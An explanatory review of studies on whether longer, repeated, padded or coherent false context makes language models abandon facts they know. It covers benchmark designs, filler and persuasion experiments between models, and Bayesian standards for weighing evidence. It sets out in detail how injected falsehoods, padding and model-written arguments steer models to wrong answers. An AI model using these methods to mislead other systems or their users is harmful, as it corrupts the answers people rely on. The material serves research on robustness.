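# Does longer or more elaborate false context override what a language model knows?

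## Two sources of an answer and how false context is tested

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Its answer to a factual question can come from two sources. The first is stored knowledge, which research papers call parametric knowledge or memory. The model learns many facts by training on a large body of text and stores them in its numerical weights. It can then recall them without any supporting text in the prompt. Even a fairly small model, for example, usually answers "Warsaw" when asked for the capital of Poland. The second source is the context, which is all the text in the prompt.

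Usually, the context either agrees with what the model knows or covers something it never learned. A knowledge conflict arises when the context contradicts what the model would otherwise answer. *Task Matters*, a study of how such conflicts affect different kinds of task, follows an earlier survey in distinguishing this conflict between context and memory from contradictions between passages in the context and from inconsistencies among the model's stored facts, which make its answer change with the phrasing of the question.

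The smallest example of false context is the prompt "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) created 62,992 prompts of this form by pairing each of 248 countries with the capitals of all the others. They count the answer as memorized if the model writes Warsaw and as taken from the context if it writes London.

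A model should not always favour what it learned in training over its prompt, or the reverse. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of the men's football World Cup. Argentina held the title from 2022 until Spain won the 2026 final, so a model trained before that match should accept the correction from its prompt. But a model that readily accepts corrections can also be misled by anyone able to insert a false sentence into the prompt. Conflicts can also arise without an adversary. Many systems now use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which puts search results into the context for the model to answer from. When Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, ran unambiguous factual questions through Google, the top ten results supported more than one answer for about a quarter of them.

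### Five versions of one false claim

"Longer" can refer to several different changes when people tend to suppose that a long, detailed falsehood misleads more than a short one.

| Version | Text placed before the question | What it adds to the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | The capital of Poland is London. | Nothing |
| Padded | The capital of Poland is London. Plant cells have stiff walls made largely of cellulose, and many contain a large vacuole that keeps the tissue firm. | Filler: length without support |
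| Elaborated | The capital of Poland is London. The president lives there, parliament meets beside the Thames, and school parties from Kraków come every spring to see the palaces. | Details that fit the claim but give no independent reason to accept it |
| Repeated | The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is London. The capital of Poland is London. | Copies |
| Backed by invented evidence | The capital of Poland is London. An act of 12 March 2019 moved the seat of government, and the national statistical yearbook has listed London as the capital ever since. | An apparent reason (there is no such act, and no such entry) |

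Suppose a model answers Warsaw after the bare version and London after the elaborated one. The cause might be the extra length, the story's coherence, or the number of times the words "London" and "Poland" appeared. Real test material combines these factors too. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) compiled ParaConflict, a set of false statements in one-sentence and one-paragraph forms. Their sample paragraph on France names Beijing as the capital and praises the city's culture and landmarks. It cites no source and offers no argument, so it is fairly pure elaboration, but it also contains the name Beijing three times. A fair test of elaboration therefore needs a comparison text of about the same length, ideally with the same number of repeats.

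Researchers make longer false passages in two main ways. Entity substitution swaps one name in a true passage, which can leave the rest of the passage inconsistent with the new name. A coherent counter-passage, which some papers call counter-memory, is a fluent text written from scratch to support the false answer, now usually by another language model.

### The standard experiment

*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) describes the basic procedure. The experimenter first asks the model questions with no context (the closed-book condition) and keeps only those it answers correctly. The experimenter then puts false text before each remaining question and asks it again. Because the question is the same, the experimenter can attribute a change in the answer to the added text.

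The filtering step, which removes questions a model can't answer correctly without context, is easy to underrate. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about the makers of films and books. Without context, GPT-5.5 answered 62% correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 52%, and DeepSeek V3 about 40%. The main results include the questions a model got wrong. In many cases where a false sentence changed a model's answer, the model therefore had no correct answer to lose. These cases are still informative, but they don't show false context overriding stored knowledge.

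A smaller difficulty is how to score replies that contain neither the false answer nor the model's own earlier answer. Jeripity Venkata's program searched each reply for both and classed these replies as "neither". In one condition, they made up 25.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies but less than 6% of each other model's. A study that drops these replies can report a noticeably different rate from one that counts them as resistance.

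Several measures recur in this research. The most direct is answer probability, the chance that the model assigns to each rival continuation, written $P(\text{London} \mid \text{prompt})$ and $P(\text{Warsaw} \mid \text{prompt})$. Experimenters can measure it only if the model exposes its probabilities. The context-following rate is the share of conflict cases in which the model gives the answer found in the context. The flip rate is the share of questions on which the added text changes the model's original answer. The two rates are equal when the test includes only questions the model originally answers correctly and allows only two answers. They differ when the model's original answer was wrong, or when it switches from Warsaw to a third answer, such as Kraków.

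Both rates miss changes in probability that don't change the model's answer. If a text raises the probability of London from 5% to 45% in a two-way choice, the model still answers Warsaw and neither rate changes, but a rise from 49% to 51% counts as a complete reversal. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a belief score instead of a real-or-fake label for much the same reason. The study gives a model a false claim with fabricated evidence and asks it to rate the claim from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe) and explain the rating. In the paper's opening illustration, the evidence raises the score from 1 to 4. Other studies use a scale of 1 to 7.

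### Following a text and believing it

A model that answers "London" has followed the context, but it is much less clear whether it has in any sense come to believe that London is the capital of Poland. Yu and colleagues point out that their prompt is ambiguous, since it could be a geography question or a reading comprehension exercise. A schoolchild who saw those two lines in a comprehension test might well write "London" while still being sure that the capital is Warsaw.

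Jeripity Venkata tested how much this ambiguity affects answers, using 100 questions with one false sentence for each. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time. When told to rely on their own knowledge, with the same sentence still in view, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%. Most of the apparent deference in those three models therefore came from how they interpreted the request. Llama 4 Maverick still gave the false answer 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%, though these two models presumably could not have answered some of the questions unaided.

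*BASIL* (2025), a framework for measuring how far models bend to a user's opinion, defines a model's beliefs as the probability estimates it gives when asked. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use stricter criteria. They test whether the model uses a false fact in tasks that touch on it only indirectly, whether the fact survives scrutiny and challenge, and whether the model's internal activity on the false statement resembles its activity on true ones. They mainly study false facts that training puts into a model, but they include prompting as a comparison. Another model wrote 20 prompts designed to be as convincing as possible, and they used the most effective one on Llama 3.3 70B.

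The prompted model usually applied the false facts in its work, except for the most absurd ones. One false fact, for example, was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, and the tasks included writing code for a smart oven. But the model often went back to the truth when the experimenters told it to answer from common sense and first principles, or had a second model argue against the false fact over four turns. A false context can evidently change much of a model's behaviour even if the model abandons the false fact when challenged.

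Looking inside the network does not settle whether a model believes false context either. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones by the model's internal activity. Slocum and colleagues found that an ordinary probe mostly classed the prompted falsehoods as true. A stricter probe, which they trained in a smaller Llama model to pick out implanted falsehoods, caught most of them, though they caution that a detectable difference need not amount to disbelief. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, found that probe readings often shift with context that has no bearing on whether the statement is true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that taking on a persona only partly shifts a model's internal truth representations. It is therefore safest to treat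 a context-following rate as a measure of the model's answers, and to speak of belief only where experimenters have asked the model for a rating or challenged its answer.

### A test on 31 open models

The fullest recent attempt to separate the components of a longer context is a September 2026 study by Fouilhé and colleagues. It began as a replication of Yu and colleagues, who had used one template and one kind of fact on two older model families, Pythia and GPT-2. The new study uses the same Poland-and-London template on 31 models with public weights: seven Pythia models (160 million to 12 billion parameters), four GPT-2 models, eleven from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and nine from Mistral's Ministral-3 family. The Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models include both base models, which have only learned to continue text, and versions trained further to follow instructions or to reason.

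The facts come from ParaConflict and are of six kinds. World capitals are the largest set, with 47,299 prompts covering 218 countries. The other sets are much smaller: the sports of 532 athletes, the writers of 500 books, the headquarters of 500 companies, the founders of 203 companies, and 193 official languages.

Around the fixed claim and question, Fouilhé and colleagues vary one thing at a time:

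- filler of up to 1,024 tokens, which may be a paragraph on plant-cell biology, a run of statements about other countries' capitals (true in one version, false in another), or Wikipedia text about a country with the relevant capital removed;
- the position of the claim, which can stand before the filler, in the middle of it, or after it and right next to the question;
- the number of copies of the claim: one, two, four or eight;
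- the wording of the question, in five forms, and of the claim, including a negated one ("is not London").

They also replace the bare sentence with ParaConflict's coherent passages. These run to about 120 tokens, close to the 128 tokens of one of the filler conditions, which allows a rough comparison of elaboration and padding at similar length. The replication upheld most of the original trends, but several results depended on the model family or the prompt's phrasing.

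The study's design limits how far its results generalize. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model the prompt as raw text to continue, without the formatting that normally marks a user's message to a chat model. They did this so that all 31 models would receive identical input, but the instruction-trained models therefore ran outside the conditions they were built for. Each model also had only ten tokens to answer, always taking its most probable next token, which left no room for a reasoning model to write out its working first, as it normally would. The study included no model above 32 billion parameters and no closed commercial model, so its results are better evidence of how the ingredients compare with one another than of how often a leading assistant of late 2026 would answer London.

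The scoring is less of a concern. Fouilhé and colleagues searched the ten generated tokens for either answer and also compared the probabilities of the two complete answers directly. Across models, the two methods' results correlate at about 0.98 for how often the stored answer wins. The correlation is lower, about 0.73, for how often the context wins, mainly because a model writing freely sometimes produces a third answer, which the direct comparison can't record.

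The study did not filter out questions that a model could not answer, but it measured closed-book recall separately. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of the facts about capitals and official languages. GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled none of the book authors, so when one of them repeats a false author from its prompt, the prompt has not overridden a stored answer. The questions about capitals and languages are therefore a better test of whether context overrides knowledge.

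### How far should a text move a careful reader?

Some movement towards a text is reasonable, since most of what people write down is true, so a high context-following rate is not necessarily bad. Probability theory provides a standard for judging when a model moves too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats the odds form of Bayes' theorem as one of the basic rules for weighing evidence. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains that logarithms make this form easier to use because they turn a product into a sum, so that each piece of evidence adds its own fixed amount.

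Write $C$ for the claim, $r_1, \dots, r_n$ for the reports in its favour, and $O(C)$ for the odds on the claim before reading, that is, the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. If the reports are independent of one another, both when the claim is true and when it is false, then

$$\log O(C \mid r_1,\dots,r_n) = \log O(C) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(r_i \mid C)}{P(r_i \mid \text{not } C)}.$$

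The fraction is the likelihood ratio of a report. A ratio of 5 means the report is five times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false.

Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 99 on a claim, a probability of 1%. One report with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the odds to 5 to 99, or just under 5%. A second independent report raises them to 25 to 99, about 20%, and a third to 125 to 99, about 56%. In natural logarithms, the odds start at −4.60 and rise by 1.61 with each report, passing zero, or even odds, on the third. If the second and third reports are instead copies of the first, made by people who would have copied it whether or not it was true, each copy is equally likely either way, given the original. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, which adds 0 to the logarithm, so the reader stays just under 5% however many copies arrive.

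The reader's initial belief matters just as much. A reader who knows geography might put the odds against London being the capital of Poland at a million to one. Three independent reports of the same strength would then raise the probability to only about 0.01%, and it would take nine to get past even odds.

By this standard, padding a claim with a paragraph about plant cells should not make it more credible, because that paragraph is no more likely to appear if the capital is London than if it is Warsaw. Repeating the claim verbatim should not make it more credible either. Invented evidence is harder to judge. A reader who cannot tell that an act of parliament is fictitious may reasonably shift towards the claim, by an amount that depends on how often people forge such evidence. It is therefore defensible for a model to shift its answer in response to an apparent statute, though it may shift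 too far, but not in response to a paragraph about plant cells.

The standard also applies to models directly. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) uses a model's own probabilities to compute two quantities for a pair of rival hypotheses: the log likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence, and the actual change in log-odds when that evidence is added to the prompt. The score is the correlation between the two. This is a fairly lenient test of coherence, since a model whose log-odds always changed by twice as much as they should would still get a perfect score.

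Adding details to a claim cannot by itself make the claim more probable, because the conjunction rule holds that $P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$. "London is the capital of Poland and parliament meets beside the Thames" is at most as probable as "London is the capital of Poland." People often feel the opposite. The essay *Burdensome Details* describes how an added detail can make a story sound more plausible while making the event less probable, because readers judge how typical the story seems rather than how likely it is.

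Specific details can make a report more believable indirectly, by what they reveal about the person supplying them. Jarvstad and Hahn (2009), in *Unreliable Sources and the Conjunction Fallacy*, tested an account by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. On this account, when sources are of doubtful reliability, a detailed statement from one can deserve more belief than a plain but unlikely statement from another. Suppose that honest informants add details 60% of the time, and that liars, who risk getting caught, do so only 20% of the time. The details then have a likelihood ratio of 3, which multiplies the report's own ratio of 5, so the reader who started at 1% should end up near 13% instead of 5%. This gain depends entirely on details being harder for liars to supply. If liars can have a language model write the details, they can add them 60% of the time too, which lowers the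 ratio to 1 and puts the reader back at 5%.

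## Whether extra length alone sways a model

According to Bayes' theorem, adding a paragraph about plant cells to the claim about London should not change a model's answer, because the paragraph names no country or capital. Fouilhé and colleagues tested this by placing 128 tokens of such prose between the false claim and the question. The rate at which Pythia-2.8B followed the context, giving the false capital instead of the real one, rose from 29% to 93%.

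The effect did not hold across the 31 models, each of which answered 2,000 questions about capitals. The rates come from directly comparing the two answers, so a fall means that the model shifted toward the stored answer. The rate fell by 28.2 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and by 38.8 in the 3-billion-parameter base version of Ministral-3, but rose by 18.2 in Qwen3-1.7B and by 22.8 in the 8-billion-parameter reasoning version of Ministral-3. Even models of the same family and size could move in opposite directions. Qwen3-4B is instruction-trained, and the rate rose by 16.4 points in its base counterpart.

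Pythia-2.8B is also the extreme case within its family. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each Pythia model preferred the false capital. Where filler was included, it was 128 tokens long. "Denial" means that the opening sentence was "The capital of Poland is not London."

| Pythia model | Claim alone | Claim, then biology | Claim, then other capitals | Denial alone | Denial, then biology |
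|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96 | 93 | 70 | 97 | 94 |
| 410M | 89 | 90 | 49 | 81 | 84 |
| 1B | 84 | 70 | 52 | 68 | 51 |
| 1.4B | 47 | 95 | 34 | 27 | 83 |
| 2.8B | 29 | 93 | 41 | 9 | 64 |
| 6.9B | 54 | 81 | 36 | 23 | 52 |
| 12B | 51 | 62 | 31 | 9 | 26 |

Adding the biology paragraph made the false answer more common only in the four larger models, which had given the stored answer about half the time or more when they read the claim alone. The three smallest models had already mostly copied the false capital, so their rate of false answers could not rise much.

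The last two columns are the most informative. When the text denied that London is the capital, Pythia-2.8B chose the denied city 9% of the time without filler and 64% of the time with it. If filler made a text more convincing, it should have lowered that rate. Without filler, the denial cut the rate from 29% to 9%, so the model had not simply missed the word "not". The filler seems to have made the model more likely to repeat a city named in the prompt, almost regardless of what the prompt said about it, rather than making the text more persuasive.

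The choice of filler also mattered at a fixed length. When the 128 tokens consisted of statements about other countries' capitals, the context-following rate fell in six of the seven Pythia models and rose only to 41% in the other, Pythia-2.8B. Fouilhé and colleagues say in one place that Wikipedia text about the country in the question, with its capital removed, lowered the rate, and in another that it had no apparent influence. Wikipedia text about the false capital's country (the United Kingdom, in the London example) favoured the false answer, but not significantly more than text about an unrelated country. But a coherent passage of similar length raised the rate in all 31 models.

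### Where the claim stands

An obvious explanation for any effect of filler could be recency, with the model copying whatever it read last. Many models contain induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current words and copy what came next. If these heads simply favoured recent text, the model should give the false capital most often when the claim is right next to the question, and less often when filler separates them.

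Pythia-2.8B did the reverse. Without filler, it chose the false capital 29% of the time. Putting the biology paragraph before the claim raised this to 40.7%, and putting it between the claim and the question raised it to 92.5%.

Recency does not explain the results with the capital statements either. With 512 tokens of these statements, Pythia-1.4B chose the false capital 29.6% of the time when the claim came before all of them, and only 7.8% when it was in the middle, nearer to the question. Fouilhé and colleagues compare this with an earlier finding that models make poor use of information in the middle of a long prompt, but they do not explain the biology result. A paragraph of prose might make the prompt look like a reading exercise, in which the text is supposed to supply the answer, though a competent reader of such an exercise would not answer "London" after a sentence denying it.

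A small change in the question could also cancel the effect. Once the biology paragraph was added, most Pythia models chose the false capital nearly every time if the prompt ended "I learned that the capital of Poland is". With the same paragraph but the ending "Of course, the capital of Poland is", Pythia models with at least 1.4 billion parameters chose it at most 20% of the time.

### Padding inside an argument

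The filler in those experiments came from no particular speaker, but Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Rambling?*, put it inside a message that argues for a false answer. One model, the persuader, received a multiple-choice question and a wrong answer, with instructions to assume the answer was true and convince others of it. A second model then saw the question and this message, presented as another participant's contribution, and had to reply with a single letter. The questions came from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and the experimenters kept only those the second model had answered correctly before seeing the message. The persuasion rate is the share of these questions on which it switched to the persuader's answer.

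Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, and a persuading model can send this reasoning with its argument or leave it out. On exam questions, sending the reasoning raised the persuasion rate by an average of 21 points across model pairs. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues replaced the reasoning with other material in one pair, Hunyuan-7B persuading Qwen2.5-7B.

| Material in place of the persuader's reasoning | Persuasion rate |
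|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Padding tokens, same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens, same length | 61.6% |
| A conclusion sentence, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

The reasoning added 19.5 points, and meaningless tokens of the same length added about four-fifths as much. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models have a length bias, treating longer messages as more convincing.

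The last row shows that a longer message isn't always more persuasive. Messages with the substitute reasoning, which came from Gemini-2.5-flash, persuaded less often than messages with no reasoning. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to flawed or contradictory content. Reasoning that conflicts with the message evidently reduces its persuasiveness by more than the added length increases it.

They then added fixed amounts of material, from 20 to 1,000 tokens. Over that range, the persuasion rate rose from 47.0% to 67.8% with padding tokens, from 54.7% to 66.2% with random tokens, and from 62.3% to 77.1% with the repeated conclusion. Both the length and the kind of material therefore mattered for this pair. Twenty padding tokens barely changed the baseline of 46.3%, while 20 random tokens added about 8 points and 20 tokens of the conclusion added 16.

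Zhao and colleagues also ran a control that changes how the 70.9% should be read. They held the added text at 362 tokens, the average length of the original reasoning, and varied how many copies of the conclusion it contained, filling the rest with padding. One copy gave a persuasion rate of about 73%, whether it was at the beginning, middle or end, and ten copies gave between 72.6% and 74.1%. Stating the conclusion once more therefore raised the rate by roughly 11 points over padding alone, and further copies added nothing at that length.

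The experimenters also ran a more natural test, raising the limit on how much the persuader could write. Longer messages usually persuaded more often, especially on the exam questions, but not with every increase in the limit. This is weaker evidence about length alone, because a persuader with more room also writes more arguments.

There are several reasons not to generalize from the padding result. It comes from one pair of models with 7 billion parameters each. The correct answer was always option A and the false one always option D. Reversing the positions preserved the overall pattern between models but changed the absolute rates. The filler, hundreds of padding tokens in the middle of a message, was also unlike anything a model usually reads. These tokens are placeholders that software adds to make texts equal in length, and models normally ignore them. Such strange input might change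 an answer for reasons other than its length. Adding padding to a message that makes no false claim would help show how much of the effect comes from this strangeness.

### Reasoning and resistance

Reasoning by the receiving model, by contrast, made it harder to persuade. Zhao and colleagues tested seven models, three of them with reasoning both on and off. Turning reasoning on in the receiving model lowered the persuasion rate on exam questions by an average of 3.4 points when the persuader sent only its argument, and by 10.4 points when it also sent its reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini and Gemini-2.5-flash with reasoning on were the hardest to persuade. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step made it only slightly harder to persuade.

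The receiving model's strength mattered more than the persuader's. Models were also persuaded more easily on matters of opinion than on exam questions, and reasoning did not consistently protect them on matters of opinion. On a five-point scale of agreement, Hunyuan-7B moved 53% of the possible distance towards Qwen2.5-7B's position with reasoning on and 87% with it off. With three other persuaders, though, the two settings differed by at most four percentage points.

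A false answer was often less persuasive when a third model passed it on. Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan-7B in 54.2% of cases directly, but in only 19.6% when Llama-3-8B received the message first and argued for the answer in its own words. For opinions, passing the message through other models sometimes made it more persuasive. With DeepSeek-R1 as the final target, the persuasion rate rose from 10.9% directly to 31.7% through two intermediaries, then fell to 21.2% through three.

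To see what the receiving model was responding to, Zhao and colleagues measured attention, the weight a network gives each earlier token when it produces the next. In an example from Qwen2.5-7B's final layer, each token of the message's conclusion received 0.63% of the attention, compared with 0.03% for each token of the explanation. Hiding the conclusion but not the explanation undid the persuasion. They caution that attention weights don't establish causes, and that hiding the conclusion can also hide the answer letter that the model would have copied. Still, these results fit the finding that one plain statement of the conclusion, surrounded by padding, persuaded more often than genuine reasoning.

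Zhao and colleagues propose a defensive prompt that tells the receiving model to identify misleading statements in the message, explain why they should not count, and then decide from the facts and its own knowledge. With Llama-3-8B as persuader, this lowered the persuasion rate in all the models they tried. However, the prompt both warns the model about the message and lets it write out an assessment before answering, while the standard prompt allows only one letter. Some of the benefit may come from reasoning before answering. The researchers also note that the prompt can make a model reject corrections it ought to accept.

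### Neutral paragraphs beside a picture

Ordinary prose had much less effect in a study of models that answer questions about images. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) selected 920 questions that all 11 of their models answered correctly, then added paragraphs arguing for a wrong answer. One such paragraph cut average accuracy from 100% to about 52%. To check whether the extra text alone was responsible, they gave two of the models paragraphs of the same length containing general comments that favoured no option.

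| Text added over four rounds | QwenVL-2.5-7B, first to fourth round | GPT-4o, first to fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral paragraph each round | 97.8% to 95.2% | 99.2% to 97.0% |
| One misleading paragraph, then neutral ones | 64.3% to 61.5% | 70.1% to 68.7% |
| A misleading paragraph each round | 64.4% to 56.6% | 69.9% to 66.5% |

The first row measures something different from the filler experiments above. It gives the errors that length causes when there is no false claim to follow, whereas Fouilhé and Zhao and their colleagues asked whether length makes an existing false claim more effective. The second row comes closer to their question. To separate the two effects, let $F(c, L)$ be the share of questions on which a model gives the false answer, where $c$ is 1 if the prompt contains the false claim and 0 if it doesn't, and $L$ is the amount of filler. The extra force that filler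 lends to the claim is then

$$\big[F(1,L) - F(1,0)\big] - \big[F(0,L) - F(0,0)\big].$$

If lost accuracy stands in for $F$ and is measured from the first round, QwenVL-2.5-7B lost 2.8 points after the misleading paragraph and 2.6 without it, a difference of 0.2. GPT-4o lost 1.4 and 2.2 points, a difference of −0.8. This calculation is rough, partly because the models had fewer correct answers left to lose after the misleading paragraph. Of the answers still correct after the first round, QwenVL-2.5-7B lost 4.4% with the misleading paragraph and 2.7% without it, while GPT-4o lost about 2% either way. By either measure, three neutral paragraphs added very little to the effect of a falsehood already in the conversation.

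The false text in this study contradicted an image rather than stored knowledge. A model has the image available on every round, but it has to recall a stored fact without any such prompt. This difference could well matter, because one misleading paragraph produced wrong answers on 47.9% of the questions about recognizing objects and 78.1% of those that needed reasoning or outside knowledge, averaged over all the models. Neutral text might therefore do more damage when there is no image. Zhang and colleagues also ran every model with its reasoning mode off.

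### Irrelevant text and stored answers

In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) provide direct evidence that irrelevant text can keep a model from using what it knows. They first identified facts that each model could give without help, then asked about those facts again after one to four irrelevant documents, with "unknown" among the options. The documents covered the same kind of topic as the question, so a question about one person's occupation might follow passages about other people's occupations. The researchers told the models to combine the information with their own knowledge.

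On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o chose "unknown" 50.4% of the time, Llama 3.1-70B 55.1% and Qwen2-7B 80.6%, while o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, did so only 6.1% of the time. The rate fell below 5% in every model when the instructions told the models to state their own knowledge before answering, so they had not lost the facts. Most of them had apparently treated the task as a search through the documents and chosen "unknown" because the answer wasn't there. These models are now old, and o1's result makes it doubtful that a current reasoning model would choose "unknown" nearly as often as the other three did.

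Jeripity Venkata treats this suppression as a baseline that is present before any conflict arises, and reports it in over 60% of cases across three domains of knowledge. Cheng and colleagues themselves give the 60% figure for scientific questions, and found that the models recalled common-sense facts much more readily.

Irrelevant text interfered far less with reading an answer from the context than with recalling a stored one. When the answer was a new fact stated in the context, adding one to four irrelevant facts changed the accuracy of GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1-70B by about one point, though the smaller Llama 3.1-8B lost 5.6 points. This suggests that padding could help a false claim without making it more credible, if the padding hinders recall of the stored answer but leaves the claim easy to find. The results for the larger Pythia models fit this account. In Qwen3-4B and the small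 Ministral-3 model, filler would have to weaken the claim's influence more than it hinders recall of the capital. Fouilhé and colleagues similarly describe the falls in those models as a dilution of the claim, but nobody has measured the two effects separately in the same model.

### What a clean test of length needs

The results don't really contradict one another, because the studies differ in so many respects. Fouilhé and colleagues fed raw text to the models and put the filler outside the claim. Zhao and colleagues gave chat models a multiple-choice question and put the filler inside another participant's argument, where it could pass for part of a fuller case. Zhang and colleagues paired an image with readable paragraphs that made no argument. A rise of 64 points in one old model, a rise of 16 in another and a change of a point or two in GPT-4o could all be accurate, but none of them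 estimates the effect of length in general.

Choosing the filler is the hardest part of the design, as a dispute about long prompts shows. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, found that models solve fewer problems in longer prompts even when they can recite the relevant passage exactly. Performance fell even when the added tokens were blank spaces. It also fell, by at least 7.9% at 30,000 tokens, when the experimenters hid the added tokens from the model's attention but kept the distance they created. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, replies that hiding text is not a fair way to test length, because it leaves a gap in the prompt unlike anything in the model's training. Liu had Qwen2.5-1.5B find an invented code number in a long prompt. Hiding 32,000 tokens of filler lowered its accuracy by 46 points,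 while the same filler did not lower accuracy when it was visible.

Liu used the same MMLU exam questions as the padding experiment and a smaller model from the same family. The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered 59.1% of the questions correctly with no filler. With about 4,000 tokens of added material, it scored 57.5% if the material was neutral text, 53.9% if the same text was hidden, and 36.0% if it was blank space. Blank space didn't cause such a large drop at about 2,000 tokens, and Zhao and colleagues added at most 1,000, so this effect doesn't account for their result. But it shows that "meaningless" filler can have large effects that ordinary text of the same length doesn't.

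Filler can also be too relevant to test length alone. In Liu's task, statements that gave a rival code for the same item did most of the harm, while statements that only shared the wording did little. The capital statements in the Pythia experiment weakened the false claim's effect even though they never mentioned the country in question. The results probably differ because Liu's codes were invented, so the models had no stored answer to fall back on when the text influenced them less.

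A clean test would therefore add ordinary prose that is irrelevant to both the correct and the false answer, and vary its length while keeping the claim's wording and distance from the question fixed. The extra text would go before the claim, with a separate condition that puts it between the claim and the question, since the two placements had very different effects in Pythia-2.8B. The test would run every length with and without the false claim, so that errors caused by general confusion aren't counted as persuasion, and would include a version that denies the claim, to detect mere copying. It would also compare the same prose inside and outside the misleading message. The model should be able to answer the questions correctly from stored knowledge, and should be tested in the chat format it was trained for, with room to reason before it replies. None of these experiments meets all of those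 conditions, and the largest effects of length come from models that are small, old or limited to a very short answer.

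## Turning a bare false claim into a coherent, detailed account

Filler had mixed effects, but the coherent passages that Fouilhé and colleagues tested raised the context-following rate in all 31 models. Such a passage is longer than the bare sentence, reads smoothly, supplies details, and usually repeats the false answer. By the conjunction rule, the details can't make the claim more probable, so we need to ask which of these changes increases the rate.

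### Swapping a name in a true passage

Early experiments suggested that models often ignore false passages. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) made false passages by entity substitution. A program replaces the mentions of the answer in a true passage with another name, usually of the same type, such as one person's name with another's.

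Studies of this kind usually report a memorization ratio. Let $k$ be the share of questions on which the model keeps the original answer, and $s$ the share on which it switches to the substitute. The ratio is then

$$M = \frac{k}{k + s}.$$

If a model gives the original answer to 30% of the questions, the substitute to 60% and something else to 10%, the ratio $M$ is one third. The context-following rate among replies that give either the original or the substitute is $1 - M$.

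In these tests, models kept their original answer in up to 20% of cases on Natural Questions, a set of questions with answers in Wikipedia, and in up to 75% on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. These were question-answering models trained on such data, and they kept the original answer less often on questions unlike those in their training. When the experimenters replaced a number or date with a name, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. This is unsurprising, because such a swap can produce a nonsensical sentence, such as one saying that a football team has "Belgium" players instead of eleven.

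Replacing a name with another of the same type also leaves traces of the original. One altered passage reprinted in *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) has Mary Quant, a British fashion designer, guarding the gates of heaven, but still mentions the keys to the kingdom, which belong to Saint Peter. In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), an altered passage describes London as the capital of the USA and the home of the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. when asked for the capital.

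Xie and colleagues attribute such answers to the incoherence of the passage, whose other details still point to the original city. A simpler possible explanation is that the word "Washington" is still in the text. Kortukov and colleagues later showed that mentioning the stored answer can have an effect even when the mention is unrelated to the rest of the passage. They took real documents that contradicted a model's answer and added that answer at the end, after the words "Unrelated text". On Natural Questions, this raised the rate at which Llama2-7B kept its answer from 1.4% to 12.5%. A substituted passage may therefore fail to override the stored answer partly because it still mentions that answer, whether or not the model detects the inconsistency.

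Incoherence can't explain all of the early resistance. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, also used substitution, but with a model that had received several passages per question during training. Its memorization ratio stayed below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on TriviaQA. The passages were no more coherent than the earlier ones, so how a model learned to use passages must have mattered too.

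### Writing the passage from scratch

Xie and colleagues replaced the edited passages with coherent counter-passages, which they made in four steps:

1. They asked the model a question with no context and had it write out its answer with supporting background. They discarded questions it could not answer.
2. They changed the answer to another of the same kind and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting the new answer.
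3. They used a separate classifier to check that each passage really supported its answer, and dropped the question if either passage failed.
4. They showed the model its own background text from the first step, and dropped the question if its answer changed.

The model then read the counter-passage and chose among its stored answer, the new answer and "uncertain". The researchers tested eight models from 2023, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama2-70B. Most of the questions came from PopQA and were about simple facts, such as the author of a book. The rest were true-or-false questions from StrategyQA that take several steps of reasoning.

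When the false passages were made by substituting names, the models tended to keep their stored answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM2. They mostly switched when the passages were written from scratch. Given two such counter-passages and none supporting its stored answer, ChatGPT followed them on about 96% of the PopQA questions, excluding "uncertain" replies, compared with 91% for GPT-4 and 84% for PaLM2. The rates varied more on the reasoning questions, from 97% for ChatGPT down to 55% for Vicuna-7B.

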